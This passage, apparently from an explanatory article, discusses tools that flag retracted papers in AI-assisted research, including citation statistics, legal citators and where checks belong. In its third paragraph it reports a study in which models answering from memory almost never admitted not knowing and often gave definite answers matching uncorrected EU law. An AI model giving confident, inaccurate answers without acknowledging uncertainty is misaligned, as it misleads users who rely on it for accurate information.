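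**Another paper repeats the claim.** Tesseract Academy counted 43,683 citations to 391 of the most-cited retracted works, all made after the works were retracted. A tool that checks only the papers it cites for retractions would pass nearly all of these citing papers, because journals haven't retracted most of them.

Lawyers have had a remedy for a similar problem since 1873, when Frank Shepard began selling printed labels showing how later judgments had treated an earlier case. Tesseract Academy proposes something similar for science, with a stronger warning on papers that cited a work after its retraction than on those that cited it before.

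A tool that attached such warnings to every paper that cites a retracted one would produce far too many. About 2% of the biomedical papers that Mohasel Arjomandi followed cited at least one retracted paper, and some of those citations are passing mentions. It would be better to warn the user only when the passage that supports the answer cites a retracted paper. This requires the full text and the reference list, so it won't work with a corpus such as peS2o, which has almost no reference lists.

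If a model answers from its weights and names no source, the tool has no identifier to look up. The model is also unlikely to respond that it doesn't know. Gracia asked five models 59 questions about corrected errors in EU law without giving them any documents. Only one of the 295 responses included a statement that the model did not know. The models gave a definite answer 127 times, and 57 of those answers (45%) matched the uncorrected text.

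A developer can make the tool search for papers before it answers any scientific question and check whether each one has been retracted. Searching only after the model has written its answer is riskier, because the tool may find a paper that looks sound but repeats a retracted claim from the answer, and cite it as support.
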